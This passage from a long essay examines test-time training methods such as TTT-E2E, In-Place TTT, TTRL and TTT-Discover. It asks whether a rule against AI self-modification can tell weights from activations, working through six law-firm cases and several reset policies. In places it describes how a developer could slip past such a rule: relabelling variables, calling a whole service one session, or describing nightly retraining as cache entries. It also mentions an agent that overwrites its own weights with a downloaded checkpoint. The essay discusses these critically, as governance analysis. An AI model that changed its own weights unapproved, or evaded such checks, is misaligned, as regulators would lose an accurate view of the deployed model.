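| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 99% |

The second and third columns nearly match. TTT-E2E seems to have retrieved the passkey only when it was still inside the attention window, so 128 rounds of retraining did not improve its exact recall. The updates evidently store patterns that help with prediction, such as a subject or a style, but lose an arbitrary string of digits.

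TTT-E2E also trains on the text it generates, taking a gradient step each time it has generated enough tokens to fill a chunk, before it continues. There is little evidence on how well this works. Tandon and colleagues used a separate language model to score continuations of 8,000 tokens, and TTT-E2E's scored slightly better than those from full attention. They also read about 20 samples and found them reasonable.

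The researchers write that TTT-E2E can be viewed as a recurrent network, which would make the changing MLPs its hidden state. A defence lawyer could quote this to argue that the model doesn't modify its own weights. But an inspector who compared the weights in the server's memory with the checkpoint would see a difference after the first chunk.

### Updating one matrix in an existing model

TTT-E2E trained its models from the beginning, which is expensive. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, start from a model that somebody has already released. The MLPs in current models usually have three matrices. Two of them produce a long list of intermediate activations, z, and the third, the down-projection, turns z into the output. In-Place TTT freezes the first two and updates the third after every chunk:

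W_new = W_old + η(v_1 z_1^T + v_2 z_2^T + … + v_n z_n^T)

The intermediate activations serve as keys, and the values v carry information about upcoming tokens. If a report mentions "Captain Osei", the update stores something close to "Osei" under the activations for "Captain". When "Captain" appears again in a later chunk, the matrix shifts the prediction towards "Osei". Storing each token under its own activations, as a TTT layer does, would put "Captain" under "Captain", which does not help predict the next word. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this argument under simplifying assumptions.

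This is the same sum of outer products as in basic linear attention, except that it starts from a trained matrix instead of zero. A court that accepted the activation defence for Kimi K3 because of how its matrix changes would have trouble rejecting it for In-Place TTT, even though the matrix there is plainly one of the model's weights.

The method can use an existing checkpoint, but the model needs further training to benefit from the updates. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without In-Place TTT. On RULER, a set of artificial tests of long-context use, the updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, they lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1%. The software resets the matrix to its trained values after each document.

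In later work from 2026, Ouyang and colleagues questioned these gains. They gave In-Place TTT and their own method, TTT-NTP, the same data and computing, and found that In-Place TTT did no better on RULER than the models as originally released. Both findings can be right, because Feng and colleagues compared In-Place TTT with a model that had received the same extra training.

In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested In-Place TTT on questions about chat histories averaging 115,000 tokens. The method raised one model's accuracy from 33.4% to 33.6% and lowered another's from 27.2% to 25.4%. They suspected that irrelevant passages were outweighing relevant ones in the matrix. To check, they used the benchmark's record of where each answer was. Strengthening the updates from those passages raised accuracy to 37.8%, and strengthening the updates from other passages reduced it to as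 little as 29.6%.

The method, Select-TTT, has no such record, so it has to estimate relevance by measuring how strongly the model's activations in each chunk predict the words of the user's question. It then makes the updates for the most relevant chunks up to ten times as strong. Two users who ask different questions about the same document therefore end up with different weights. The two models reached 37.4% and 28.8%.

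TTT-NTP changes the same matrix, but the value it stores for each token is based on the layer's own activations at the next token. When someone uses the model, it reads the whole prompt first and then makes a single change, ΔW, which minimises

‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X holds the intermediate activations for up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt, Y holds the values they should produce, and the second term keeps the change small. A formula gives the best ΔW without gradient steps. The software adds a scaled version of ΔW to W, generates the answer and then restores the original matrix. RULER scores rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points across four models. A rule that defined self-modification as training by gradient descent would arguably not cover this method, even though the method changes a trained matrix for every prompt.

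### Training on rewards

All these methods take their training signal from the input or from the model's own predictions, and nothing checks whether the model has succeeded at a task. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes many attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A model can get better this way without ever seeing a correct solution. Phrases such as "improve itself" in the Beijing red lines fit reinforcement learning much better than they fit a memory that adapts to a document.

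The difficulty at test time is finding a source for the score. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote in which the model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained model outperformed a majority vote of the original model, because the votes improved as the model did. Results varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

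The obvious danger is that the method rewards a popular wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a case in which this happens and that answer's share of the vote grows. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the vote can also be wrong by chance, when the sampled answers do not reflect the answer the model usually gives.

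Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL over a whole benchmark, up to 80 times, and kept the changes throughout, so it does not really retrain the model for each question. The resulting model also did better on benchmarks it had not trained on, so its ability had changed more generally. A different method in *LADDER* (2025), also called test-time reinforcement learning, works on one question at a time. It generates variants of a difficult integral, trains on them, answers the original question and then restores the model's earlier weights. Tandon and colleagues mention a similar step in AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after training on easier versions of each problem.

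*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to open research problems where a program can score any proposed solution. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a rank-32 LoRA adapter on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Each of the 50 training steps uses 512 attempts at the same problem, for a total of 25,600 attempts, and the whole run costs about $500.

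Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a researcher who wants a record needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Four attempts scoring 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as four scoring 1, 1, 1 and 5. With β = 1, J is 2 for the first group and about 3.7 for the second.

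The method set records at the time on most of the problems its developers tried. Its code for one graphics-processor task ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. It also slightly improved the best known bound on a problem of Paul Erdős, from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the trained model only to find a solution, so the user can delete the adapter when the run ends. Resetting the weights is less reassuring here than for a model that has only read a document, because the user still has the solution afterwards. If the problem had been to find a weakness in a bank's software, the user would still know the weakness after restoring the original weights.

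The table gives the usual set-up for each method.

| Method | Weights that change | Training signal | Number of updates | What happens to the update by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation (2017 version) | All, or a small added matrix | Next-token loss on the text | One per five words | Carries on through the text, fading towards the trained weights |
| Test-time training on one image | Shared early layers | Predicting the image's rotation | Ten per image | Discarded; the online version keeps it |
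| Tent | Scale and shift parameters of normalisation layers | Entropy of the model's own predictions | Repeated for each batch of inputs | Usually carries over to the next batch |
| ARC test-time training | Added LoRA adapter | Practice puzzles made from the examples | Two passes over at most 250 practice puzzles | Used for one puzzle only |
| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | Next-token loss on the context | One per 1,000 tokens | Next sequence starts from the learned initial weights |
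| In-Place TTT, Select-TTT | Down-projection matrices in some MLPs | Information about upcoming tokens; Select-TTT adds relevance to the question | One per chunk, typically 512 to 2,048 tokens | In-Place TTT resets at the end of each document |
| TTT-NTP | Down-projection matrices in some MLPs | The layer's activations at the next token | One calculation per prompt | Original matrix restored after each answer |
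| TTRL | The model's own parameters | Agreement with the majority answer | 10 to 80 passes over a benchmark | Kept throughout the benchmark |
| *LADDER*'s test-time method | The model's own parameters | Reward on variants of one question | A training run per question | Rolled back before the next question |
| TTT-Discover | Added LoRA adapter | Score of each proposed solution | 50 per problem | No further use once the run has produced a solution |

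## Can weights still be told apart from activations?

An ordinary transformer adds keys and values to a cache as it reads. Kimi K3 updates a matrix, Titans trains a small network, TTT-E2E retrains some of its own weights until the document ends, and TTRL retrains a model's weights and keeps the result. Each design differs only a little from the one before it. Yet most people would say that an ordinary transformer doesn't change its weights and that TTRL does, so a regulator enforcing the sample rule would have to decide which design is the first to count as changing them.

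Perhaps there is no such point, because the distinction itself has broken down. The case for this view, the erasure argument for short, has four steps:

1. Fast weights do the work of weights.
2. The network computes them from its input, as it computes activations.
3. No principled feature separates them from a KV cache.
4. A rule about weights therefore either covers every model that processes a context or draws an arbitrary line.

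An early form of the argument came up in a forum discussion about AI safety. One participant thought that going a century or so with AIs that cannot modify themselves would be a good precaution. Another replied that merely learning a fact could count as self-modification, since whoever learns it will presumably behave differently afterwards. If so, a ban on self-modification would also ban learning. The second participant did not draw that conclusion, but asked for a way to tell safe kinds of self-modification from unsafe ones. Somebody suggested counting only structural changes, not changes to beliefs and memories. This doesn't help with Titans, which stores its memories in a network's weights.

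The idea that changing weights and changing activity can stand in for each other is much older. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, recall that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts discussed alterable connections between neurons in 1943. McCulloch and Pitts proposed replacing these connections with fixed ones arranged in loops, where circulating signals could imitate a changed connection.

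### Six test cases

Suppose a law firm has a model read a contract of 100,000 tokens. Six versions of the model cover most of the range:

- Case A is an ordinary transformer, which stores the contract's keys and values in its KV cache.
- Case B is a linear-attention model, which writes the contract into a matrix that started at zero.
- Case C has a Titans-type memory, a small network inside the model that takes gradient steps as it reads.
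- Case D updates some of the model's own trained weights, as TTT-E2E does, and resets them after the contract.
- Case E makes the same updates and keeps them, so they affect the next client's documents too.
- Case F has a memory like the one in B or C, but the firm saves its state to disk in the evening and reloads it the next morning.

Almost everyone who supports the sample rule would want it to allow A, and to forbid E unless a regulator had approved the update. A test that gets either case wrong is of little use.

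### The work that weights do

The first step of the argument is plainly true of the arithmetic. In case B, the layer multiplies its query by the matrix just as any layer multiplies its input by its weights. But the same holds for case A. If K and V hold the stored keys and values side by side, the output of an attention layer is

y = V softmax(K^T q)

which is also the formula for a small two-layer network. K is its first weight matrix, the softmax is the nonlinear function in the middle, and V is the second matrix. After 1,000 tokens this network has 1,000 hidden units, one for each token. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) makes a similar observation about recurrent networks, whose changing states can serve as the weights of a conventional network, "blurring the distinction between a weight and an activation".

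But weights also hold the model's general knowledge. If the law firm's software deletes the matrix in case B, the model loses the contract but can still read English and explain what an indemnity clause is. Deleting the slow weights would leave no model at all. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* describes the traditional division similarly: activities represent the current or recent input, and weights capture regularities across inputs. The paper says there is "no good reason" to stop at two types of variable. It proposes adding fast weights as a third type between them, not merging all three.

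As for the second step, every number in case B's matrix does come from the contract, through slow weights that determine what to write. In case D, a weight that TTT-E2E updates depends on both the contract and the training data, because halfway through the contract it equals its trained value plus the sum of about fifty small changes.

Training data are inputs too, however. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's initial training as a form of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or a fact from the context without any training. The context here is the entire training set. On that view, slow weights are also numbers computed from an input, so the second step no longer distinguishes fast weights from slow ones. To distinguish them, the step has to mean that a fast weight depends on the particular document the model is reading now.

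*Nested Learning* is probably the strongest current statement of the erasure argument, although it is about designing better models, not about law. It treats a whole network and its training process as a set of memories that update at different rates. A standard transformer has only the two extremes, because attention responds to every token and the MLP weights never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues built a model, Hope, with memories that update at several rates in between, which leaves no obvious gap in which to put a legal boundary. The memories can still be ordered by update rate, though, and the fastest and slowest are as far apart as in a standard transformer.

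### Four ways to draw the line

The third step is a claim that a feature does not exist, so we can test it by looking for that feature. There are four natural candidates.

The simplest test is what engineers call the number. They don't call cached keys weights, but they do use that word for the trained matrices in cases D and E. For B and C, the answer depends on whom the court asks, since people disagree about whether W is a "hidden state". The sample code that Sun and colleagues published for a TTT layer registers the matrices that produce keys, values and queries as parameters, but keeps W in an ordinary object and updates it by hand. A programmer could register W as well by editing a few lines, and the model could still produce the same outputs. A company could therefore comply with a rule based on names by relabelling its variables. The meanings of the names also shift. *Nested Learning*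 uses "parameters" for the memory of a recurrent network and even for the momentum in an optimiser, under the heading "Models Have More Parameters Than We Knew".

A lawyer might prefer to define a weight by its function, as a number that multiplies other numbers. This definition covers all six cases, since the keys in a KV cache multiply the query. It even covers ordinary activations that last for a fraction of a second, because in the MLPs of Google's Gemma models, one list of activations multiplies another, entry by entry. The definition also misses some numbers that are clearly parameters. Many networks have biases, which are trained numbers that a layer adds to its output and doesn't multiply by anything. Some of the parameters that Tent changes are added in this way. If a system retrained only its biases and kept the changes, it would be an instance of case E, but a rule based on this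 definition would not cover it.

The third candidate is the update rule. Perhaps a number is a weight if a loss gradient changes it, as happens in training. This seems to separate C, D and E from A. But in B, adding v k^T to the matrix is already a gradient step on a suitable loss. Irie and Gershman list such a loss for each of ten update rules, including those of plain linear attention and Mamba2.

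The problem is that any sequence of additions can be written as gradient descent on a suitable loss, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning without training*. Suppose a page counter, W, goes up by 1 each time the model turns a page. If the loss is −W, the gradient is −1, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 gives W + 1, and the counter qualifies as learning by gradient descent.

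Requiring the loss to measure something useful would be difficult, because usefulness to the whole model is hard to judge from the inner loss. The LaCT model that Liu and colleagues trained to climb its inner loss worked about as well as the one that descended it. The more serious fault of a gradient rule is that it misses some self-modification. An agent that downloads a different checkpoint and overwrites its own weights with it changes every weight without computing a gradient, so the rule would not cover it at all.

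The remaining criterion is sharing, which counts a number as a weight if all inputs share it. Every conversation uses the same slow weights but has its own cache or matrix. This criterion gives the expected answers for A and E, and classifies B the same way as A. In case C, it separates the starting weights of a TTT memory, which are the same for every text, from the memory's later values.

Defining weights as the numbers that all inputs share also gives odd results. If a company computes the keys and values of its standing instructions once and reuses them for every customer, they count as weights, and correcting a typo in the instructions changes the model's weights. The company could also give each of ten million customers a private adapter that keeps learning for years, and by this test it would have changed no weights, because no two customers share an adapter.

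| Case | Do engineers call it a weight? | Does it multiply other numbers? | Does a loss gradient change it? | Do all inputs share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, KV cache | No | Yes | Not in the usual description | No |
| B, linear attention | They disagree | Yes | Yes, if one chooses that description | No |
| C, Titans-type memory | They disagree | Yes | Yes | Only starting values set in training |
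| D, own weights, then reset | Yes | Nearly always | Usually; TTT-NTP uses a formula instead | The trained values, but not the changed ones |
| E, own weights, kept | Yes | Nearly always | Usually, but not if the system copies in a new file | Yes |
| F, saved memory | Mostly "state" or "memory" | Yes | Perhaps while reading, but not on reloading | Only later sessions that load it |

Sharing is the best of these criteria because it classifies the two easy cases correctly and a company can't evade it just by changing a label. But it puts a KV cache and a fast-weight matrix in the same category, so it doesn't refute the third step.

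Unlike a matrix, a cache grows with the text and keeps each token's entry separate, so software can delete one entry without changing the others. It is hard to see why either difference should matter to someone worried about AI that rewrites itself. The erasure argument seems right about the border between A and B.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

A mathematical result seems to extend the argument by showing that even case A changes weights. Dherin and colleagues studied a transformer block, in which an attention layer passes its output to an MLP. Let A be the attention layer's output for some token without context, and let δA be the change in that output when the context is added. Let W be the MLP's first weight matrix. With the context, the MLP first computes W(A + δA).

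Could the block get the same result without the context, if W were different? It could, provided that the change ΔW satisfies ΔW A = W δA. The smallest change that does so is

ΔW = (W δA) A^T / |A|²

where |A|² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Multiplying this by A gives A^T A on the right, which cancels |A|² and leaves W δA.

In a simple example, W is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns its input unchanged. The attention output A is (1, 0) without the context and becomes (1, 1) with it, so δA is (0, 1). W δA is then also (0, 1). Since |A|² is 1, ΔW is the outer product of (0, 1) and (1, 0), with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding ΔW to W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). For the context-free input (1, 0), this changed matrix returns (1, 1), the same output the original matrix gives with the context.

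However long the context, the change is a single outer product, so it has rank one. It has the same form as a write to a linear-attention matrix or a LoRA adapter at rank 1. Real transformer blocks also add their input back to their output, so the full theorem adds a second correction, to a bias. In a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, Dherin and colleagues found that the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other token positions.

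Many current language models have no biases to correct. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* by changing two matrices and a list of scaling factors in each block. They tested the method on versions of Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a single-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the patched model gave almost the same probabilities for each next token as the original model gave with it.

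So a user who pastes a style guide into a chatbot gets the same output as a user whose chatbot has different weights and no style guide. This equivalence strongly supports the erasure argument. If the sample rule covers any change equivalent to a weight change, it covers every prompt.

The details of the result count against that reading, because the patch depends on the token as well as the context. Suppose that for a second token attention outputs (2, 0) without the context and (2, 1) with it, so δA is again (0, 1). The matrix that was exact for the first token now returns (2, 2), which is wrong. The second token needs its own ΔW, with rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). In the Gemma experiment, the software had to compute a new set of patches for every token it generated. Dherin and colleagues say that in general no single fixed update can represent a context exactly.

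Even for one token, the patch is not unique. In the example, a ΔW with rows (0, a) and (1, b) works for any a and b, and the formula picks the smallest such ΔW. Goldwaser and colleagues add that one could in theory put the whole effect of the context into the last layer, although this runs into practical problems. If a prompt really changed the weights, there should be a single answer to which weights it changed and by how much.

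To compute the patch for Gemma, the software first ran the original model with the full prompt and recorded the activations at every layer, then worked out what changes would reproduce them. The identity also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which has learned nothing with or without a prompt.

Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because it belongs to a computation that is "never performed on the hardware". They also show what performing it would involve. In a one-layer transformer, they combined the patches for up to 100 sample queries into a single fixed patch, which they call a thought patch. With more samples, it became a better approximation for queries outside the sample. If a company added a thought patch to its model's weights, an inspector could find it by comparing files. The system would be case D or E,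 depending on whether the company later removed the patch.

### Gradient descent without any weights

Other research makes the bolder claim that a transformer reading examples is in effect training a small model on them. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that one layer of linear attention can exactly reproduce one step of gradient descent on a regression problem.

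Suppose the task is to find a number w such that y = wx, given the examples (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 4). If w starts at 0 and the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient is −5. A step of size 0.4 then moves w to 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

A linear-attention layer can treat each x as a key, each y as a value and the new x as a query. It then computes 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30. If its slow weights scale this by 0.2, the step size divided by the number of examples, the answer is again 6. But the layer computes the prediction directly from the examples, without having to store a w that changes from 0 to 2.

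von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples of ten numbers each. Training arrived at weights that closely matched the ones they had worked out by hand. This is real evidence that a network can learn to imitate a learning algorithm. They expected it to explain only a limited part of what happens in a full transformer, since their layers had no softmax and saw nothing but regression.

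Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the result doesn't carry over to real language models. In a model with token vectors as long as those of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, over 99.99% of the entries in the hand-built key and query matrices would be zero. The actual matrices in LLaMA-7B have far fewer entries near zero. Shuffling the examples also changes a language model's answers, but it doesn't change the result of gradient descent on the whole batch. They measured this with eight examples from a news-classification dataset, in ten different orders. They also found that prompting LLaMA-7B with examples changed its output probabilities in different ways than fine-tuning it on the same examples.

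The argument from order is weaker against gradient descent that takes one example at a time, because the order of the examples affects the result. LLaMA-7B is also a very old model. Still, Shen and colleagues concluded only that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis" for models trained on ordinary text, which seems fair.

Their criticism does not affect the theorem about ΔW, which is true of any weights and therefore of LLaMA's. That theorem covers nearly every transformer, but by itself it does not establish whether the model is learning. The regression result is that a few small networks run a recognisable learning algorithm. Neither result shows that an ordinary chatbot trains itself on its prompts.

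### Same output, different contents

Two calculations can give the same answer and leave different things in memory. In the regression example, gradient descent leaves behind w = 2, which can still be used for predictions after the examples are gone. Attention keeps the two examples in the context and doesn't change the layer's weights, so there are no weights to restore once the examples are deleted. A second user whose request runs on the same copy of the model at the same time gets the model exactly as the developer released it.

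These differences matter to people who worry about AI systems rewriting themselves. The equivalence theorems don't capture them because the theorems are designed to compare only the outputs for a given input.

The theorems also prove too much, since they run in both directions. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* supplies the reverse equivalence, in which a trained weight matrix is a sum of stored examples, and *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) puts it in a short formula:

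W = W_0 + e_1 x_1^T + e_2 x_2^T + … + e_N x_N^T

Here x_n is the layer's input at training step n, and e_n is the error signal scaled by the step size. The first example of training, in which the row (0.5, 1) became (0.7, 1.1), fits this pattern. The software could instead have kept the old row and stored the input (2, 1) with the correction 0.1. For the new input (0, 1), the old row gives 1 and the stored example adds 0.1 × (2×0 + 1×1) = 0.1. The total is 1.1, the same as the retrained row gives.

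Nobody would run a large model this way, because the work for each answer would grow with the number of training examples. But if an equivalent description were enough to settle what a system does, a company in case E could retrain its model every night and tell the regulator that it had only added entries to a cache. A court that accepted both theorems would have to ban case A, because every prompt can be described as a weight change, and allow case E, because every weight change can be described as a longer list of stored examples.

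It makes more sense to ask which numbers the machine stores and overwrites, though efficient software can skip some updates. Sun and colleagues made training more than five times as fast on their hardware by calculating a batch's outputs and final weights directly, without computing the intermediate weights W_1, W_2 and so on. This hardly matters for the sample rule, because one unapproved change per batch violates it, just as 16 would.

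### The line that researchers keep

Many researchers who work on these models can easily tell memory from weights. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) write S_t for everything the model updates as it reads and θ for what it learned in training. They acknowledge that in a TTT layer, part of S_t is the parameter vector of a small predictor, but they count it as memory because it is specific to one sequence, while θ stays fixed when the model is in use.

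Their experiment depends on the distinction. To make models retain facts for longer, they trained them on simulated text-adventure worlds and asked about details such as an object's location thousands of tokens after the text had last mentioned it. Training a LaCT model with 760 million parameters this way took 128 updates to θ. They then froze θ and tested the model on BABILong, whose texts it had not been trained on. It got 31.1% right, compared with 25.6% for a version trained on the same worlds without the questions. The improved retention came from the slow weights, so it carried over to every new text, whereas the memory's contents from a particular text did not.

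Irie and Gershman sort the numbers in a network into three groups: those that last for a single time step, those that carry over from one step to the next, and those that stay frozen after training. Fast weights and the KV cache both fall into the second group. This grouping, which they draw as a diagram, is the third step of the erasure argument, but they don't see it as a threat to the idea of a trained parameter. They concede that "fast" and "slow" are poor names when a learning algorithm also updates the slow weights at every time step, but say such algorithms are uncommon in practice.

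*Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) puts the boundary elsewhere, between cases A and C. It contrasts ordinary transformers, where in-context learning exists only in activations and attention patterns, with "plastic" transformers that explicitly modify their weights as they run. A developer of a plastic model therefore could not use the paper to argue that the model leaves its weights unchanged. Researchers widely agree that slow weights are a separate category, but not on whether fast weights should be called weights at all.

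This blocks the last step of the erasure argument, which goes from the fact that a KV cache and a linear-attention matrix belong together to the claim that a rule about weights must cover both or be arbitrary. A drafter can leave both out and protect the trained weights that every user shares. There is good reason to draw the line there. When those weights change, what the model learned from one client's contract can affect its answers to the next client, and the test results for the released checkpoint no longer describe the model that everyone is using. If each conversation has its own memory, neither happens merely because the model in case A or B has read a contract.

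The sample rule doesn't draw this line, because it uses the word "weights" without specifying which ones. Even a better version would have trouble with two of the six cases. In case D, the system overwrites trained weights, but no other client is affected if it makes a separate copy for each contract and then discards it. In case F, the trained weights never change, but on Tuesday morning the model still retains what it read on Monday. If the firm reloads the same memory every day for a year, the system may end up differing more from the model the regulator tested than the system in case D ever does. None of the four criteria accounts for how long a change lasts.

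## Discarding, keeping and restoring the changes

In cases D and E, the law firm runs the same model and makes the same updates to its trained weights, except that in D it restores the old weights after each contract. Most people would allow D more readily than E, which suggests drawing the line at whether a change lasts beyond the input that caused it, a test that doesn't depend on what a weight is.

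### One algorithm under four reset policies

A system can discard its changes at several points. If it resets after each input, it processes every image or document starting from the weights the developer released. If it resets after each session, changes build up over a conversation or a working day and then disappear. If it resets after each domain, changes last until the kind of input changes, for example when a camera goes from fog into sunshine. If it never resets, changes stay until something overwrites them.

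Tent, which adjusts a classifier's scale and shift parameters to make its predictions more confident, can run under any of these policies. Niu and colleagues note that it updates with every batch, but that whether the changes are reset or kept depends on the deployment. Suppose a delivery van's camera uses Tent, and one scale parameter starts at its released value of 1 and rises by 0.0001 with each batch of foggy images. (Real steps vary in size and direction.) The van processes 200 batches per trip and makes ten trips before the fog lifts.

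| Reset policy | Highest value in the fog | Value once the van is in sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| After each input (here, a batch) | 1.0001 | Starts from 1 at each batch |
| After each session (here, a trip) | 1.02 | Starts from 1 at each trip |
| After each domain | 1.2 | 1, if the software notices the change |
| None | 1.2 | Continues from 1.2 |

The update formula is the same in every row, so it doesn't determine how long an update lasts. Neither does the amount of data behind the update, which Niu and colleagues treat as independent of duration. A system can learn from a single picture and keep the result for a year, or learn from a robot's long series of actions and discard what it learned when the task ends.

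Resetting the model after each domain is the hardest policy to apply outside a laboratory, because it requires knowing when one domain ends and the next begins. Researchers who test the policy know when they switch from one set of images to the next, but fog thins gradually, with no clear end in the camera feed. Niu and colleagues call resetting after each domain unrealistic for systems that run for a long time in a changing environment.

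Short intervals between resets stop a bad update from spreading, while longer ones let the model reuse what it has learned. A model that never resets can forget how to handle earlier conditions, and its mistakes can accumulate because it trains on its own wrong answers. Some methods therefore restore part of the model without waiting for any boundary. CoTTA, for example, returns randomly chosen weights to their original values as it runs. If a system restored 2% of its weights after every batch, about half of them would have been restored at least once after 35 batches, yet the whole model might never match its checkpoint again. Other methods in the survey undo updates that seem to have done harm. An engineer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether such systems reset constantly or never.

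### Transient and session-ephemeral changes

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) offers a vocabulary for such differences. It sorts 48 ways of adapting a trained model along six dimensions, one of which is how long the change lasts.

Two of the categories cover temporary changes. A "session-ephemeral" change comes from the input, such as a few worked examples in a prompt, or from extra computation on that input. The weights never change, and the effect ends with the request or session. A "transient" change alters the model's internal state while it runs. The main example is test-time adaptation, in which the software changes some weights and then restores them.

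Whether the weights change doesn't quite separate the two categories, because "transient" also covers activation steering, which changes no weights. An engineer adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, such as towards refusing more requests. The effect disappears without any repair.

Changed weights need separate treatment because restoring them can introduce errors. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 10 to a weight of 0.123 gives 10.1, and subtracting 10 again leaves 0.1 instead of 0.123. Real updates are far smaller, but the errors could add up over millions of inputs. Copying the original values back from a saved file avoids the problem. Afdideh and colleagues want developers to verify the restoration continuously, so that traces of one input don't leak into the next.

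Two further categories matter for the law firm. "Unbounded cumulative" changes pile up in the weights with no planned end. "Version-persistent" changes leave the weights alone but live in something the company stores and maintains, such as a standing system prompt or a library of documents. The six test cases then fall roughly as follows:

| Case | Closest category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A, KV cache | Session-ephemeral | The contract is only context |
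| B, linear attention | Session-ephemeral or transient | It depends on whether the matrix counts as context or as altered internal state |
| C, Titans-type memory | Transient, if it resets | The memory takes gradient steps and then returns to its starting values |
| D, own weights, then reset | Transient | The software restores the trained weights |
| E, own weights, kept | Unbounded cumulative | Each contract adds to the last |
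| F, saved memory | Version-persistent | The trained weights stay fixed, but a stored file affects later sessions |

Case F, which fits none of the usual definitions of a weight, has a natural place here, next to the system prompt.

The taxonomy attaches no legal consequence to any category. Afdideh and colleagues argue that the consequence also depends on a system's intended use, its level of risk and the applicable law, so the same document-retrieval system could face different duties in customer support and in a clinic. A category can indicate which evidence a regulator might want, which for a transient change would be proof that the reset works. Unbounded cumulative learning goes beyond what a manufacturer can specify in advance in an FDA change control plan, so it may call for closer monitoring after release.

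One entry in the taxonomy is already out of date. It lists test-time adaptation only for smaller models, calling gradient computation during use "computationally prohibitive" for large language models. But TTT-Discover does this on a model with about 120 billion parameters, for around $500 a problem. The entry also describes test-time adaptation as reverting its updates before the next prediction, which Tent often doesn't do. Afdideh and colleagues say that anyone documenting a real deployment should classify what it actually does. By that rule, Tent in the delivery van would be transient under the first policy and unbounded cumulative under the last.

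### How two surveys use persistence

Researchers who survey this field also disagree about how much persistence matters. Niu and colleagues say a deployed model learns when feedback triggers an update to state that the system is designed to rewrite, and the system then uses the updated state. The change may last for one input or for years. They exclude KV caches and ordinary hidden states because these change as a normal part of running the model.

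*Continual Learning in Transition* requires a change to persist for it to count as continual learning. It excludes searching through many possible answers, because the system is usually the same after it answers the query. Yet its examples of learning during use include TTT layers and TTT-E2E, whose changes normally end with the document. These changes persist only in that early tokens affect how the model handles later ones, which is also true of a KV cache. "Persistent" therefore means little unless the definition specifies whether a change must outlast a token, a document, a session or a customer's account.

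The definition in Niu and colleagues' survey has a different weakness, in how it handles linear attention. A delta-rule layer corrects its matrix according to an error, which looks like feedback, whereas the simplest linear attention only adds to its matrix, which looks like an ordinary hidden state. The definition would then count the first layer as learning but not the second, although they do almost the same job.

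They also leave out systems that only collect data during use and train on it later in a separate process. This suits a survey of what models do while they run. A regulator could hardly use the same exclusion, because it would exempt a company that retrained its model every night on the day's conversations, even though the model would be different each morning.

### Four hard examples

**A session that lasts for weeks.** Suppose an agent has three weeks to move a bank's old software to a new system, and its memory resets when the job is done. At 50 tokens a second without a break, it would process about 91 million tokens. A KV cache of half a megabyte per token would reach roughly 45 terabytes, so an ordinary transformer would have to drop or summarise older text long before the end. *Continual Learning in Transition* warns that a summary can silently reverse a hard-won improvement. A Titans-type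 memory stays the same size however much it reads, so memory growth doesn't force the session to stop.

For those three weeks, the server's working memory holds the changes as fast weights. They disappear when the session ends, so a rule that requires a reset after each session allows them. But by the third week the agent may differ from the tested model far more than a chatbot that keeps small changes overnight does. The company also decides what counts as a session, and could call its entire service one session that began on launch day. Afdideh and colleagues expect the boundary between running an agent and permanently adapting it to become less clear as agents build up long-term memory.

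**A saved and copied memory.** Suppose the law firm lets a TTT model read 10,000 old contracts, saves the resulting memory and loads it into every lawyer's session. The trained weights stay the same, so the checkpoint still matches its hash, but the change persists in a second file. For a model with as many fast weights as Kimi K3, that file would be about 0.2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

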